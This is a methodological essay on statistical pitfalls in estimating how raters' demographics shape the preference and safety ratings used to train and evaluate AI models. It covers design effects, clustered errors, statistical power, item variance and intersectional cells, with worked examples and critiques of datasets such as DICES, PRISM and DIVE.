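# Statistical pitfalls in measuring how raters' demographics affect their preferences

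## What does it mean for a rater's group to affect a preference?

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge what those systems produce. A rater might score a chatbot's answer for safety on a five-point scale, or pick the better of two answers to the same question. Companies use these scores and choices, called preference data, to train new models and test finished ones. Many studies report that the judgments differ with the rater's gender, age, ethnicity, politics or country. The difference between the average judgments of two such groups is a group gap. A group gap takes only a few lines of code to compute, but interpreting it takes much longer because the same number can support several quite different claims.

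### How judgments become training data

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people have written. They then show raters pairs of answers, record which one each rater prefers, and fit a second model, called a reward model, that tends to give preferred answers higher scores. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Developers use ratings on a scale mostly for safety testing, but they can also turn them into comparisons, since a rater who gives one answer 80 and another 60 has in effect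 ranked them.

Differences between groups matter because the standard reward model uses a single reward function for everybody. If raters want different things, Liu and colleagues warn, the estimated rewards can be biased and the trained model can fit its intended users badly. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, simulated this with ratings of 21 language models. They repeatedly drew 100 people from a sample built to resemble the US population, selected the model those people rated highest on average, and computed how well it would suit various groups. When they drew only white participants, the selected models looked slightly better for the population as a whole and worse for non-white participants. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of ranking first when a participant saw it beside three others, so much of the disagreement would remain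 even with better sampling.

The same problem arises in testing, where developers increasingly use AI judges in place of people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether an AI judge can stand in for a human rater. On one safety dataset, four AI judges passed when the test pooled all raters, but only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. The dataset has only 22 Latinx raters, so this failure justifies a closer look at those judges but doesn't yet prove that they misjudge what Latinx people think.

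### Four claims that papers often merge

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people how harmful they personally found a set of AI-generated images, on a scale from 0 to 4. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85. A reader could take at least four things from this:

- The sample claim: these women gave higher scores than these men.
- The population claim: women in some wider population would give higher scores than men in it.
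- The prediction claim: knowing that a rater is a woman helps in guessing her answer.
- The causal claim: being a woman, or something that tends to go with it, raises the score.

A claim about the sample needs only correct arithmetic, but a claim about a population must specify which population. Rastogi and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and took only fluent English speakers in the US or UK who had some education beyond secondary school and had opted in to studies with harmful content. A significance test accounts for chance in which people were drawn from that pool, but not for differences between women in the pool and women outside it.

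A real difference in averages can also be nearly useless for prediction. After adjustment for age, ethnicity and topic, a woman in this study gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), raters' demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings. Li and colleagues fairly object that most of the variation in their data comes from the prompts, which limits what any trait could explain. Still, those traits would be little help in guessing an individual's rating.

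The easiest mistake in wording is to describe an association as a causal effect. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, write of the "influence" of demographics and ask how background affects ratings, but their regressions establish associations. They found that Black participants rated the same comments as more offensive than other groups did, with age, gender and education held constant. Raters' traits are correlated, however, so a coefficient on one trait can include the effect of another that the researchers left out. In the data of Li and colleagues, for example, conservative raters were more religious, and older or better-educated raters had higher incomes. Researchers cannot assign ethnicity at random to separate its effect from those of other traits.

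Many researchers hold a weaker causal view, in which the demographic label only stands in for something else that affects preferences. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, treat demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. This is more plausible than the idea that a census category itself affects judgment, but it is still a causal claim, and the natural way to support it is to measure the experience. Li and colleagues did this for one experience when they asked raters about their own exposure to online toxicity, and found that it was among the strongest predictors of a high harm rating.

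Establishing one of the four claims does not necessarily establish those before it. A trait can predict answers without causing them. It can also affect answers without leaving a visible gap between groups. For example, being older might make people stricter about insults but also more likely to miss insults phrased in slang, and the two effects could cancel out.

All four claims are about raters' answers, and inferring preferences from those answers takes a further step. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the usual pipeline assumes that each person has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that averaging over disagreement recovers the true signal. How far these assumptions hold varies with the task and the rater. If a group of raters had no settled view of a response, a difference between their labels and another group's does not reflect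 a difference in what the two groups want.

### A model of ratings

An equation helps to keep the claims apart. Write $Y_{ij}$ for the rating that rater $i$, a member of group $g$, gives to item $j$:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \gamma_g + u_i + v_j + w_{gj} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Suppose a rater gives an image 3 on the 0-to-4 harm scale. The rating might break down like this, with invented numbers:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
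|---|---|---|
| $\mu$, overall mean | The average rating over all raters and items | 1.5 |
| $\gamma_g$, group effect | How much stricter the group is on average, over all items | +0.2 |
| $u_i$, rater effect | How much stricter this person is than the group's average | −0.4 |
| $v_j$, item effect | How much worse this image is than the average image | +1.0 |
| $w_{gj}$, group-by-item effect | How much more this group minds this particular image | +0.3 |
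| $\varepsilon_{ij}$, residual noise | Everything left over | +0.4 |

This equation is a multilevel model, a regression with separate variance terms for raters and for items. For yes-or-no ratings, the right-hand side, without the residual term, gives the log-odds of a "yes" instead of the rating itself. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) fitted close variants of this equation to eight datasets. It started with rater and item effects alone, then added group terms and checked whether the fit improved.

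The group effect and the group-by-item effect are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues found no significant overall effect of race or ethnicity on harm ratings, yet race and ethnicity did change how much weight raters gave to potential harm to children. The groups were about equally strict on average and differed over particular prompts. (The interactions were small, and the regression had no rater effect, which tends to make such results look more certain than they are.)

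Residual noise also combines different kinds of variation. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, distinguish a rater's stable interpretation of an item from a momentary slip. In their illustration, one person finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive on two occasions and another finds it inoffensive on both, which is a stable difference of interpretation. A rater who calls "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" offensive the first time but not the second, and who on reflection thinks it inoffensive, has made a slip. If each rater sees each item only once, both kinds of variation end up in $\varepsilon_{ij}$ and no analysis can separate them, so researchers have to ask the same rater about the same item again.

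The equation also makes the distance between the sample claim and the population claim exact. Average the ratings within groups A and B, and subtract:

$$\bar Y_A - \bar Y_B = (\gamma_A - \gamma_B) + (\bar u_A - \bar u_B) + (\bar v_A - \bar v_B) + (\bar w_A - \bar w_B) + (\bar\varepsilon_A - \bar\varepsilon_B)$$

The left side is the gap in the sample. The population claim concerns $\gamma_A - \gamma_B$, along with the group-by-item differences if the claim covers only items of a certain kind. The term $\bar u_A - \bar u_B$ reflects chance differences in which raters were hired, such as ten unusually strict people from one group. Collecting more ratings from the same ten does not reduce it. Whether the prediction claim is worth making depends largely on how large the rater effects are compared with the group effects, which is an empirical question.

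### A model of choices

Most reward models learn from choices, and choices need a different equation. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard one in RLHF, each answer has a reward $r$, and the log-odds that a rater picks answer A over answer B equal $r(A) - r(B)$. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, such as its length, its caution or its accuracy, then fitting the model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers, as Liu and colleagues show. Letting the weights vary by group and by person gives

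$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ picks } A)}{P(i \text{ picks } B)} = \sum_k (\beta_k + b_{gk} + c_{ik})\,(x_{Ak} - x_{Bk})$$

Here $x_{Ak}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in answer A, $\beta_k$ is the average weight on that feature, $b_{gk}$ is how much the group's weight differs from the average, and $c_{ik}$ is how much the individual's weight differs from the group's. Economists use the term "mixed logit" for a model whose weights vary across a population. *MixDPO* (2026) applies this idea to language-model training by replacing a single fixed preference strength with a distribution.

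Now take a rater who is harsh on everything and marks every answer down by an amount $h$. The difference in reward becomes

$$[r(A) - h] - [r(B) - h] = r(A) - r(B)$$

and the harshness has gone. With rewards of 2 and 1, an ordinary rater picks A with probability 0.73. A rater who takes 1.5 off both answers has rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, and also picks A with probability 0.73.

The cancellation reaches further than individual temperament. Take the rating equation, treat A and B as two items, and subtract one rater's rating of B from the same rater's rating of A. The overall mean, the group effect and the rater effect all drop out. What remains is

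$$Y_{iA} - Y_{iB} = (v_A - v_B) + (w_{gA} - w_{gB}) + (\varepsilon_{iA} - \varepsilon_{iB})$$

and the only group term in it is the group-by-item effect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, add that anything which depends on the prompt alone, and simply adds to the reward of every answer, cancels in the same way. So if a group affects choices at all, its members must put a different weight on some feature in which the two answers differ. That includes odd features, such as which answer stood on the left.

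We can't tell from the 0.23 gap between women's and men's harm scores alone which of two images women would choose. If women score every image 0.23 higher than men do, both groups would make the same choices. The gap would still matter to a developer who blocks every image with an average score above 2, because higher scores can push an image over that threshold.

A difference in weights shows up in choices. Suppose answer A is more cautious, answer B is more detailed, and each has one unit of its own feature and none of the other. If group 1 gives caution a weight of 1.0 and detail a weight of 0.4, its log-odds of picking A are 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is a probability of 0.65. If group 2 gives both features a weight of 0.4, its probability of picking A is 0.50. The odds ratio, which is group 1's odds of picking A divided by group 2's, is about 1.8.

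In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), participants chose between an ordinary answer and one rewritten to reduce risk, and most preferred the rewritten one. Those with a South Asian first language were "50% less likely" than native English speakers to do so. That figure comes from an odds ratio, so it means half the odds, not half the percentage. If 80 in 100 native English speakers chose the rewritten answer (odds of 4 to 1), then about 67 in 100 participants with a South Asian first language would choose it (2 to 1), not 40. It is also hard to be sure which feature of the answers the two groups weighed differently. A rewritten answer may differ in tone and length as well as in caution, and when features always change together, no number of comparisons can separate their weights.

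Differences in carelessness between groups can look like differences in values. Liu and colleagues describe models in which a reliability factor multiplies each rater's whole reward difference, so that a careless rater's choices are closer to random. A group with more careless raters then has smaller weights on every feature, whereas a group that cares less about caution should have a smaller weight on caution and roughly unchanged weights on other features.

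### Crossed and nested designs

Whether a study can separate any of these terms depends on which raters judged which items. In a crossed design, different raters judge the same items, whereas in a nested design, each rater or group judges a separate set of items. The grid below has two raters from group A and two from group B. Items 1 and 2 are mild, and items 3 and 4 are severe. The groups do not differ, but A2 and B2 are one point stricter than A1 and B1.

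| Rater | Crossed: item 1 | item 2 | item 3 | item 4 | Nested: item 1 | item 2 | item 3 | item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| A2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| B2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | – | – | 4 | 4 |

In the crossed half, both groups average 2.5. In the nested half, group A averages 1.5 and group B averages 3.5, and the entire two-point gap comes from the items. An analyst with only the nested data could not tell this gap from a real difference between the groups.

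Groups can be crossed with items without every person rating every item. For the D3 dataset, described in *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) gave each of 4,309 people only 40 online comments, but had at least three raters from each of eight world regions judge every comment. Regions and comments are therefore crossed, even though most pairs of individuals share few comments or none. Similarly, each rater in Rastogi and colleagues' DIVE dataset saw about 50 of the 1,000 images, but the raters in each of the 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity together covered 936 images on average.

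PRISM is the important nested case, because participants wrote their own prompts and rated the answers, so each conversation has one rater. This makes the data realistic, but it confounds raters' demographics with the topics they choose. Kirk and colleagues found that older participants talked more about elections and travel, and that women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. They also found that one model, palm-2, ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, while another, mistral-7b, ranked seven places higher among Africans. Differences in either taste or topic could explain these shifts. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer some reassurance. They found that 84% of the clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as chance would produce, and that people still disagreed when they had asked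 the same question. However, their example of a shared question, "Does God exist?", had only 14 raters, which is enough to illustrate disagreement but too few to measure a gap between groups.

Comparing answers to the same prompt removes only part of this confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the prompt often changes which features people value. For example, the ideal summary is shorter than the ideal short story. If one group asks for more summaries, its members will seem to prefer brevity more strongly, even if everyone would agree about any given request. Assigning prompts at random solves that problem, but it doesn't strengthen the causal claim about group membership, because the raters' identities and everything associated with them are still not randomly assigned.

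### The main datasets

Much of the evidence on rater groups comes from seven datasets. In four of them (the two DICES sets, DIVE and PRISM), raters judged an AI system's output. PluriHarms raters judged prompts that a user might send to an AI system, and D3 and most of POPQUORN concern text that people wrote. None of the seven consists of simple choices between two answers. PRISM comes closest, because the conversation continued with the model the participant rated highest, so the top rating was also a choice. Published counts for the same dataset can differ, mainly because analysts drop inattentive raters or those with missing answers; the table gives the totals from the dataset papers.

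| Dataset | Raters | Items | Raters per item | Traits recorded | Ratings or choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 (Aroyo and colleagues) | 123, of whom 104 passed quality checks; all in the US | 350 chatbot conversations | All of them | Gender, age, race/ethnicity | Ratings: safe, unsafe or unsure |
| DICES-990 (Aroyo and colleagues) | 173, in the US and India | 990 chatbot conversations | 60–70 | Country, gender, age, race/ethnicity | Ratings: safe, unsafe or unsure |
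| DIVE (Rastogi and colleagues) | 637 | 1,000 prompts with generated images | About 32 | Gender, age, ethnicity | Ratings: harm, five points |
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations | 1 | Gender, age, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, countries of birth and residence | Ratings: 1–100 slider, with an implied choice of model |
| PluriHarms (Li and colleagues) | 100 | 150 prompts | All of them | 10 demographic and 21 psychological measures | Ratings: harm, 0–100 |
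| D3 (Davani and colleagues) | 4,309, in 21 countries | 4,554 online comments | At least 24 | Region, gender, age, socio-economic status, moral values | Ratings: offensiveness, five points |
| POPQUORN (Pei and Jurgens) | 1,484 over four tasks; 262 for offensiveness, 506 for politeness | 7,647; 1,500 comments and 3,718 emails for those two tasks | 8.7 for offensiveness, 6.7 for politeness | Gender, age, race, education | Ratings, five points, for those two tasks; written or highlighted answers for the others |

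## Does a large number of ratings make a large sample?

In the DICES-350 dataset, 104 retained raters each judged all 350 conversations, giving 36,400 overall safety ratings. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) introduces its analysis of DICES data with one conversation, in which a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called the reply unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Each person judged it once, so the comparison uses 48 ratings from 48 people, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points. Averaging over all 350 conversations would use 16,800 ratings from these two groups, but still from the same 48 people.

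Ratings from one person are not independent, because someone who is strict about one item tends to be strict about the next. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, asked three Bangla speakers to score, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Each rater scored the same 2,320 outputs, and their averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. If the most generous rater had been the only woman, the gap between women and men would have been almost 1.3 points. That gap would have been highly significant in a test that treated all 6,960 ratings as independent, even though it came from only one woman and two men.

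### The standard error of a group gap

The standard error of a gap is how much the gap would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new raters. We can derive it from the rating equation in the previous section. We assume that both groups rate the same items, so the item effects cancel, and we leave out the group-by-item effects until later. Each group has $n$ raters, who each give $m$ ratings. The standard deviation of the rater effects is $\sigma_u$, and that of the residual noise is $\sigma_\varepsilon$.

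Now average one person's $m$ ratings. The residuals partly cancel, so their variance falls to $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/m$. The rater effect does not shrink at all, because it is the same number in every one of the $m$ ratings. The average therefore has variance $\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/m$. Averaging over $n$ people divides this by $n$, and subtracting one group's average from the other's doubles it:

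$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_u^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{m}\right)}$$

More ratings per person reduce only the residual part, whereas more people reduce everything. An analyst who treats the $nm$ ratings in each group as independent will instead compute

$$SE_{\text{naive}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)}{nm}}$$

Squaring both and dividing gives the design effect, the factor by which repeated ratings from the same people inflate the variance:

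$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between raters. The term comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Economists call the same factor the Moulton factor, and MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that the errors from ignoring it "can be enormous when clusters are large". In this case, a cluster is the set of ratings from one person. The factor applies in full to demographic comparisons because a rater's group, like the rater effect, is the same in every rating that person gives.

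Suppose raters use a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 15 points between raters and 25 points of residual noise. There are two groups of 25 people, and each person rates 350 items. The share of variance between raters is 225/850, or 26.5%, so the design effect is 1 + 349 × 0.265, or about 93. Treating the ratings as independent gives a standard error of 0.44 points for the difference between the group means, but the correct figure is 4.3. Each group's 8,750 ratings estimate its mean about as precisely as 94 ratings from 94 different people would.

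The table shows what happens when the same 50 people rate fewer or more items.

| Items per rater | Total ratings | Naive standard error | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 3.69 | 5.29 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.84 | 4.53 |
| 350 | 17,500 | 0.44 | 4.26 |
| 3,500 | 175,000 | 0.14 | 4.24 |

Beyond about 20 items, extra ratings mostly make the naive figure more misleading. Even if the two groups did not differ, the naive test at 350 items would show a significant gap about 84% of the time.

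Even a small share of variance between raters can produce a large design effect. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, treats medical questions as the clusters. In its planning calculations, a 5% share between questions gives a design effect of 3.35 with 48 items per cluster. With 350 items per cluster, the same share would give a design effect of about 18.

Choices between answers remove a rater's strictness, but they don't remove a rater's tastes. Someone who likes long answers will favour them in comparison after comparison, so choices from one person are not independent either. The emoji ratings illustrate the point, since each rater scored all eight models and strictness cancels when the models are compared. One extra emoji went with a score 0.33 points higher from one rater and 0.09 points higher from another, and made no clear difference for the third. When Sadab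 and Sakhawat tested the 28 pairs of models with the sentence as the unit of analysis, 19 differences were significant. With the rater as the unit, none were. Leaving out a single rater changed the winning model in two of the three possible cases. They calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. (Three raters also give a test very little power, so the absence of significant differences doesn't mean the models are equally good.)

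### What size of gap can a study detect?

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant gap if a real gap of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which requires a true gap of 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of estimates to reach that threshold. In the invented study, the standard error is 4.26 points, so the true gap would have to be about 12 points (2.8 × 4.26) for the study to have 80% power.

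That is a large gap. The difference between women's and men's harm ratings in the DIVE image dataset, 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 4, would be about 6 points on a 100-point scale. To find the number of raters needed to detect a gap of $\Delta$ points, set $\Delta$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{\Delta^2}\left(\sigma_u^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{m}\right)$$

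For a gap of 5 points and 350 items per rater, this gives about 142 people in each group. Unlimited items per rater would lower this only to 141. Few of the groups in the main datasets are that large, and groups defined by several traits at once are even smaller.

Published advice on the number of raters is often about quantities other than the gap between populations. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) concludes that 20 annotators per item are enough to estimate polarization, meaning how far the ratings of an item split into opposing camps. That may be right for polarization, but it doesn't carry over to a gap between populations, because the same 20 people could rate every item, with ten or fewer of them from the smaller group.

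### Why significant results from small studies mislead

Finding a significant gap in a small study doesn't prove that the gap is big enough for the study to have been adequate. To explain why, Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, consider what would happen if researchers repeated a study many times and kept only the significant results. A sign error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. A magnitude error is an exaggeration of the true effect. They measure this exaggeration by dividing the average size of the significant estimates by the true size.

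In the invented study, an estimate has to be more than 8.3 points from zero to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, then, no significant estimate can be close to correct. The calculation for three possible true gaps, using the normal distribution, comes out as follows:

| True gap | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average size of a significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
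| 2 points | 8% | 10% | 10 points |
| 5 points | 22% | 0.4% | 11 points |
| 12 points | 80% | Almost none | 13 points |

The last column hardly changes. A reader who sees a significant gap of 11 points can't tell from that number whether the true gap is closer to 2 points or 12, and needs outside evidence about how large such gaps usually are.

Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey that was far too small for its question, even though it had 2,972 independent respondents. The most attractive parents in it were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Other research on the sex ratio at birth has mostly found differences of around one point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the effect about eightfold.

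*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* questions the usefulness of these measures. It argues that researchers would do better to test whether an effect exceeds a minimum size that matters, and to report the smallest estimate that could have reached significance. That estimate is the 8.3 points above, and calculating it doesn't require a guess about the true gap. Whichever statistics researchers use, readers should distrust the size of a gap that only just reached significance in a small sample.

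### Items are a sample too

All the standard errors so far measure how much an estimate would vary with new raters and the same items. But most claims cover more than the items that were rated. "Women judge AI images more strictly than men" is about AI images in general, not just the 1,000 in one dataset, and the gap may be wider for some images than for others.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called the corresponding mistake in language research the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers would test people on a small set of words, allow for variation among the people but not among the words, and then draw conclusions about the whole language. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated tests that allow for only one of these two sources of variation. In extreme cases, the false positive rate was ten or more times the intended rate. With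 a 5% threshold, that means at least half of tests come out positive when no effect exists.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the correct standard errors for a range of designs. When each rater belongs to one group and both groups rate the same items, the formula gains one term:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_u^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{m}\right) + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

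Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true group gap across items, which comes from the group-by-item effects. Adding raters does not reduce this term. If $\tau$ is 10 points, the standard error in the invented study, which has 350 items, rises only from 4.26 to 4.29. The term matters more in studies with many raters and few items. Homan and colleagues mention earlier work in which 641 raters judged just 15 social media posts. With 15 items and the same $\tau$, the standard error could not fall below 2.6 points, however many raters took part. Choosing very similar items would reduce $\tau$, but, as Judd and colleagues point out, the conclusion would then cover only items of that kind. If the two groups rate different items, all the variation among items adds to the standard error, not only the variation in the gap.

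Whether to include the item term depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how two groups rate its own fixed set of test prompts can leave it out. The result will then apply to other participants, as Wolsiefer notes, but only with exactly the same stimuli. Similarly, if a platform wants to describe only its own ten moderators, the differences among them are part of what it wants to describe and add no uncertainty. Hardly any research on demographic groups is of that kind, because it draws conclusions about women or conservatives in general, not just those who signed up.

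### Three thousand labels from 34 people

A recent study of election content shows how much the choice of unit can matter. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 1,000 social media posts about the 2024 US election, mainly to check labels produced by language models. Three workers rated each post yes or no for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire, rather than choosing between AI responses. Wang and colleagues then ran chi-square tests, which compare the observed counts with the counts expected if workers' traits made no difference. The largest chi-square, 222.49 (p < 0.001), was for the link between ideology and the speculation label. They conclude that demographics "measurably influenced" the labels, and they describe the trends as small but statistically reliable.

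The tests counted about 3,000 assignments, but only 34 people produced them, at about 88 posts each. Three of the 34 were Republicans, and one described themselves as very conservative.

Wang and colleagues report that their three Republican workers applied the hate speech label more often than the other workers did. If two of them had labelled 8% of posts as hate speech, the same rate as the other workers, and the third had labelled 32%, the Republican rate would be 16%, twice that of the rest. A test on the roughly 264 Republican ratings that ignored which worker gave each rating would put this difference more than four standard errors from zero, even though it came entirely from one person.

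Dividing a chi-square statistic by the design effect gives a rough correction. With 88 posts per worker, the design effect is $1 + 87\rho$. The value of $\rho$ in these data is unknown, but we can easily calculate how large it would have to be to raise each result's p-value above 0.05.

| Label and trait | Reported chi-square | Significance disappears if the share of variance between raters exceeds |
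|---|---|---|
| Speculation, by ideology | 222.49 | 26% |
| Hate speech, by ideology | 111.99 | 12% |
| Speculation, by party | 89.80 | 12% |
| Conspiracy, by party | 17.28 | 1.4% |
| Conspiracy, by ideology | 15.54 | 0.7% |

The two conspiracy results almost certainly don't survive the correction, since that would require workers to differ remarkably little in how readily they used a label. The two middle results are doubtful. In the emoji study, 29% of the variance lay between raters, though that was a different task with only three people. The link between speculation and ideology might survive, but the correction is lenient because it assumes that workers had equal workloads and that every group contained a reasonable number of them. The pattern is also odd for an ideological effect, since centrists and independents used the speculation label most and the trend from left to right was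 very weak (a correlation of about −0.07). The published p-values don't establish the link, but it could be worth following up with a few hundred workers.

### Analyses that count raters

The simplest correct method is to average each person's ratings and compare the averages. In the invented study, this means an ordinary t-test on 50 numbers, which gives the correct standard error of about 4.3. It works well when everyone has rated the same items. When they haven't, three other methods are available.

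One fix is to include a rater term in the model, as in the multilevel equation from the previous section. The rater effects must be random, meaning that the model treats them as draws from a distribution. Separate fixed coefficients for every rater would completely absorb the group gap. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (Luo, Card and Jurafsky, 2020) used random terms for both raters and items. It collected 16,400 judgments from 398 people on whether sentences from news articles present global warming as a serious concern. Republicans were 1.05 times as likely as non-Republicans to answer "agree", with a standard deviation of 0.016 on that estimate. The effect is small, but it is about three standard deviations from no effect and is based on far more people than the election results. Using such a model is unusual. Among the original papers for eight safety datasets, Saakyan and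 colleagues found only one that had used multilevel regression.

Another method keeps the ordinary regression but uses clustered standard errors. The software adds up each rater's contributions to the estimate before squaring them, so that errors in the same direction from one person are not treated as independent. MacKinnon and colleagues favour this approach partly because it needs no assumption about how one person's ratings are related to each other. It changes only the uncertainty, not the estimated gap. If the claim extends to new items, the analyst can cluster by both rater and item. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) made a correction of this kind for regressions on data from language models rather than human raters, with up to 2,700 biographical profiles answering each of 116 survey questions. The large effects of ideology remained significant, while several small coefficients for race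 and age did not.

The last method resamples whole raters. The analyst draws 25 people at random from each group of 25, allowing repeats, keeps all the ratings of everyone drawn, and computes the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the computed gaps estimates the standard error. A common mistake is to resample individual ratings instead, which reproduces the naive figure of 0.44.

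None of these methods works well with very few raters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters, and puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. The number of clusters in each group also matters. In the simulations of *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), the usual clustered tests produce far too many false positives when one of the two groups has only a few clusters, even if the other has many. One popular resampling method has the opposite problem and almost never finds a significant difference. With three Republicans, resampling whole raters can produce only ten different combinations. With one very conservative worker, it picks the same person every time, so the estimated uncertainty for that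 group is zero.

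## What can be said about raters who share several traits at once?

Groups of one or three people, like the very conservative and Republican workers in the election study, become common when researchers divide raters by several traits at once. A group that shares several traits, such as Black women under 30, is called an intersectional cell. The name comes from intersectionality, a term the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in 1989 for the way forms of discrimination combine. An employer might treat Black men and White women fairly but still discriminate against Black women, and separate figures for race and sex could miss that discrimination.

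Suppose a coded insult against Black people circulates mainly among the young. Young Black raters might recognise it when older Black raters and young White raters do not. Being both young and Black would raise the score by more than the two separate effects added together. Statisticians call this excess an interaction. But people can share a distinctive experience without showing an interaction in their ratings. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, stress that failing to find an interaction neither proves nor disproves that such experiences exist.

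### How quickly the cells empty

Each added trait multiplies the number of cells, or combinations of traits, while the number of raters stays the same. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues planned 12 cells by age and ethnicity, with ten raters in each. Splitting those cells by gender leaves about five raters per cell, and splitting again by two levels of education leaves two or three. Only 27 of the 104 raters retained in the final sample were in the oldest age group, so splitting them by five ethnic groups and two genders leaves an average of fewer than three per cell.

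Even large surveys can include very few people with some combinations of traits. Evans and colleagues simulated a health survey of 33,000 people with realistic proportions of each group. Five traits produced 384 combinations, with an average of 86 people in each, but 37 combinations had fewer than ten.

### What 252 raters showed

The most detailed attempt to estimate such effects in AI safety ratings combines both DICES sets. Homan and colleagues first described it in 2023, and *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter, revised account. After dropping some unreliable raters, they had 101,286 overall ratings of 1,340 conversations from 252 people. Of these raters, 48 identified as White, 24 as East Asian and 10 as Indigenous, while 44 gave no ethnicity.

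The cumulative probit model assumes that each rater has an underlying perception of risk, on a scale where residual noise has a standard deviation of 1. A rater answers "safe" if that perception is below a first threshold, "unsure" if it is between the first threshold and a higher one, and "unsafe" if it is above both. The model also includes a random term for each rater and each conversation.

Homan and colleagues say they chose among seven candidate models, though their table lists eight. Two have no demographic terms, three add the traits separately, and three also let ethnicity interact with the other traits. The interactions barely improved the score for predicting held-out ratings, which rose from −47,374 to −47,349, and Homan and colleagues describe the predictive power as roughly the same. The apparent improvement of about 9,000 from adding demographics is probably an artefact, because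 the score is a sum over ratings and would improve if the software dropped the raters with no recorded ethnicity.

Their main intersectional findings, on the model's own scale, are these:

| Interaction | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian × woman | −0.78 | −1.46 to −0.13 |
| South Asian × woman | 0.50 | −0.07 to 1.08 |
| Indigenous × high-school education or less | 1.14 | −0.23 to 2.75 |
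| Indigenous × severity of the conversation | 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.43 |

A positive number means a shift towards "unsafe". A shift of −0.78 would lower a 50% chance of answering "unsafe" to 22%.

The 2023 paper reports that East Asian women are 53.5% less likely than White men to give an "unsafe" rating. That figure comes from exponentiating the interaction coefficient, which gives an odds ratio in a logistic model but not in a probit model. More importantly, the interaction measures how the gender gap differs between East Asian and White raters, not how East Asian women differ from White men. White women scored 0.20 higher than White men, while East Asian women scored 0.58 lower than East Asian men.

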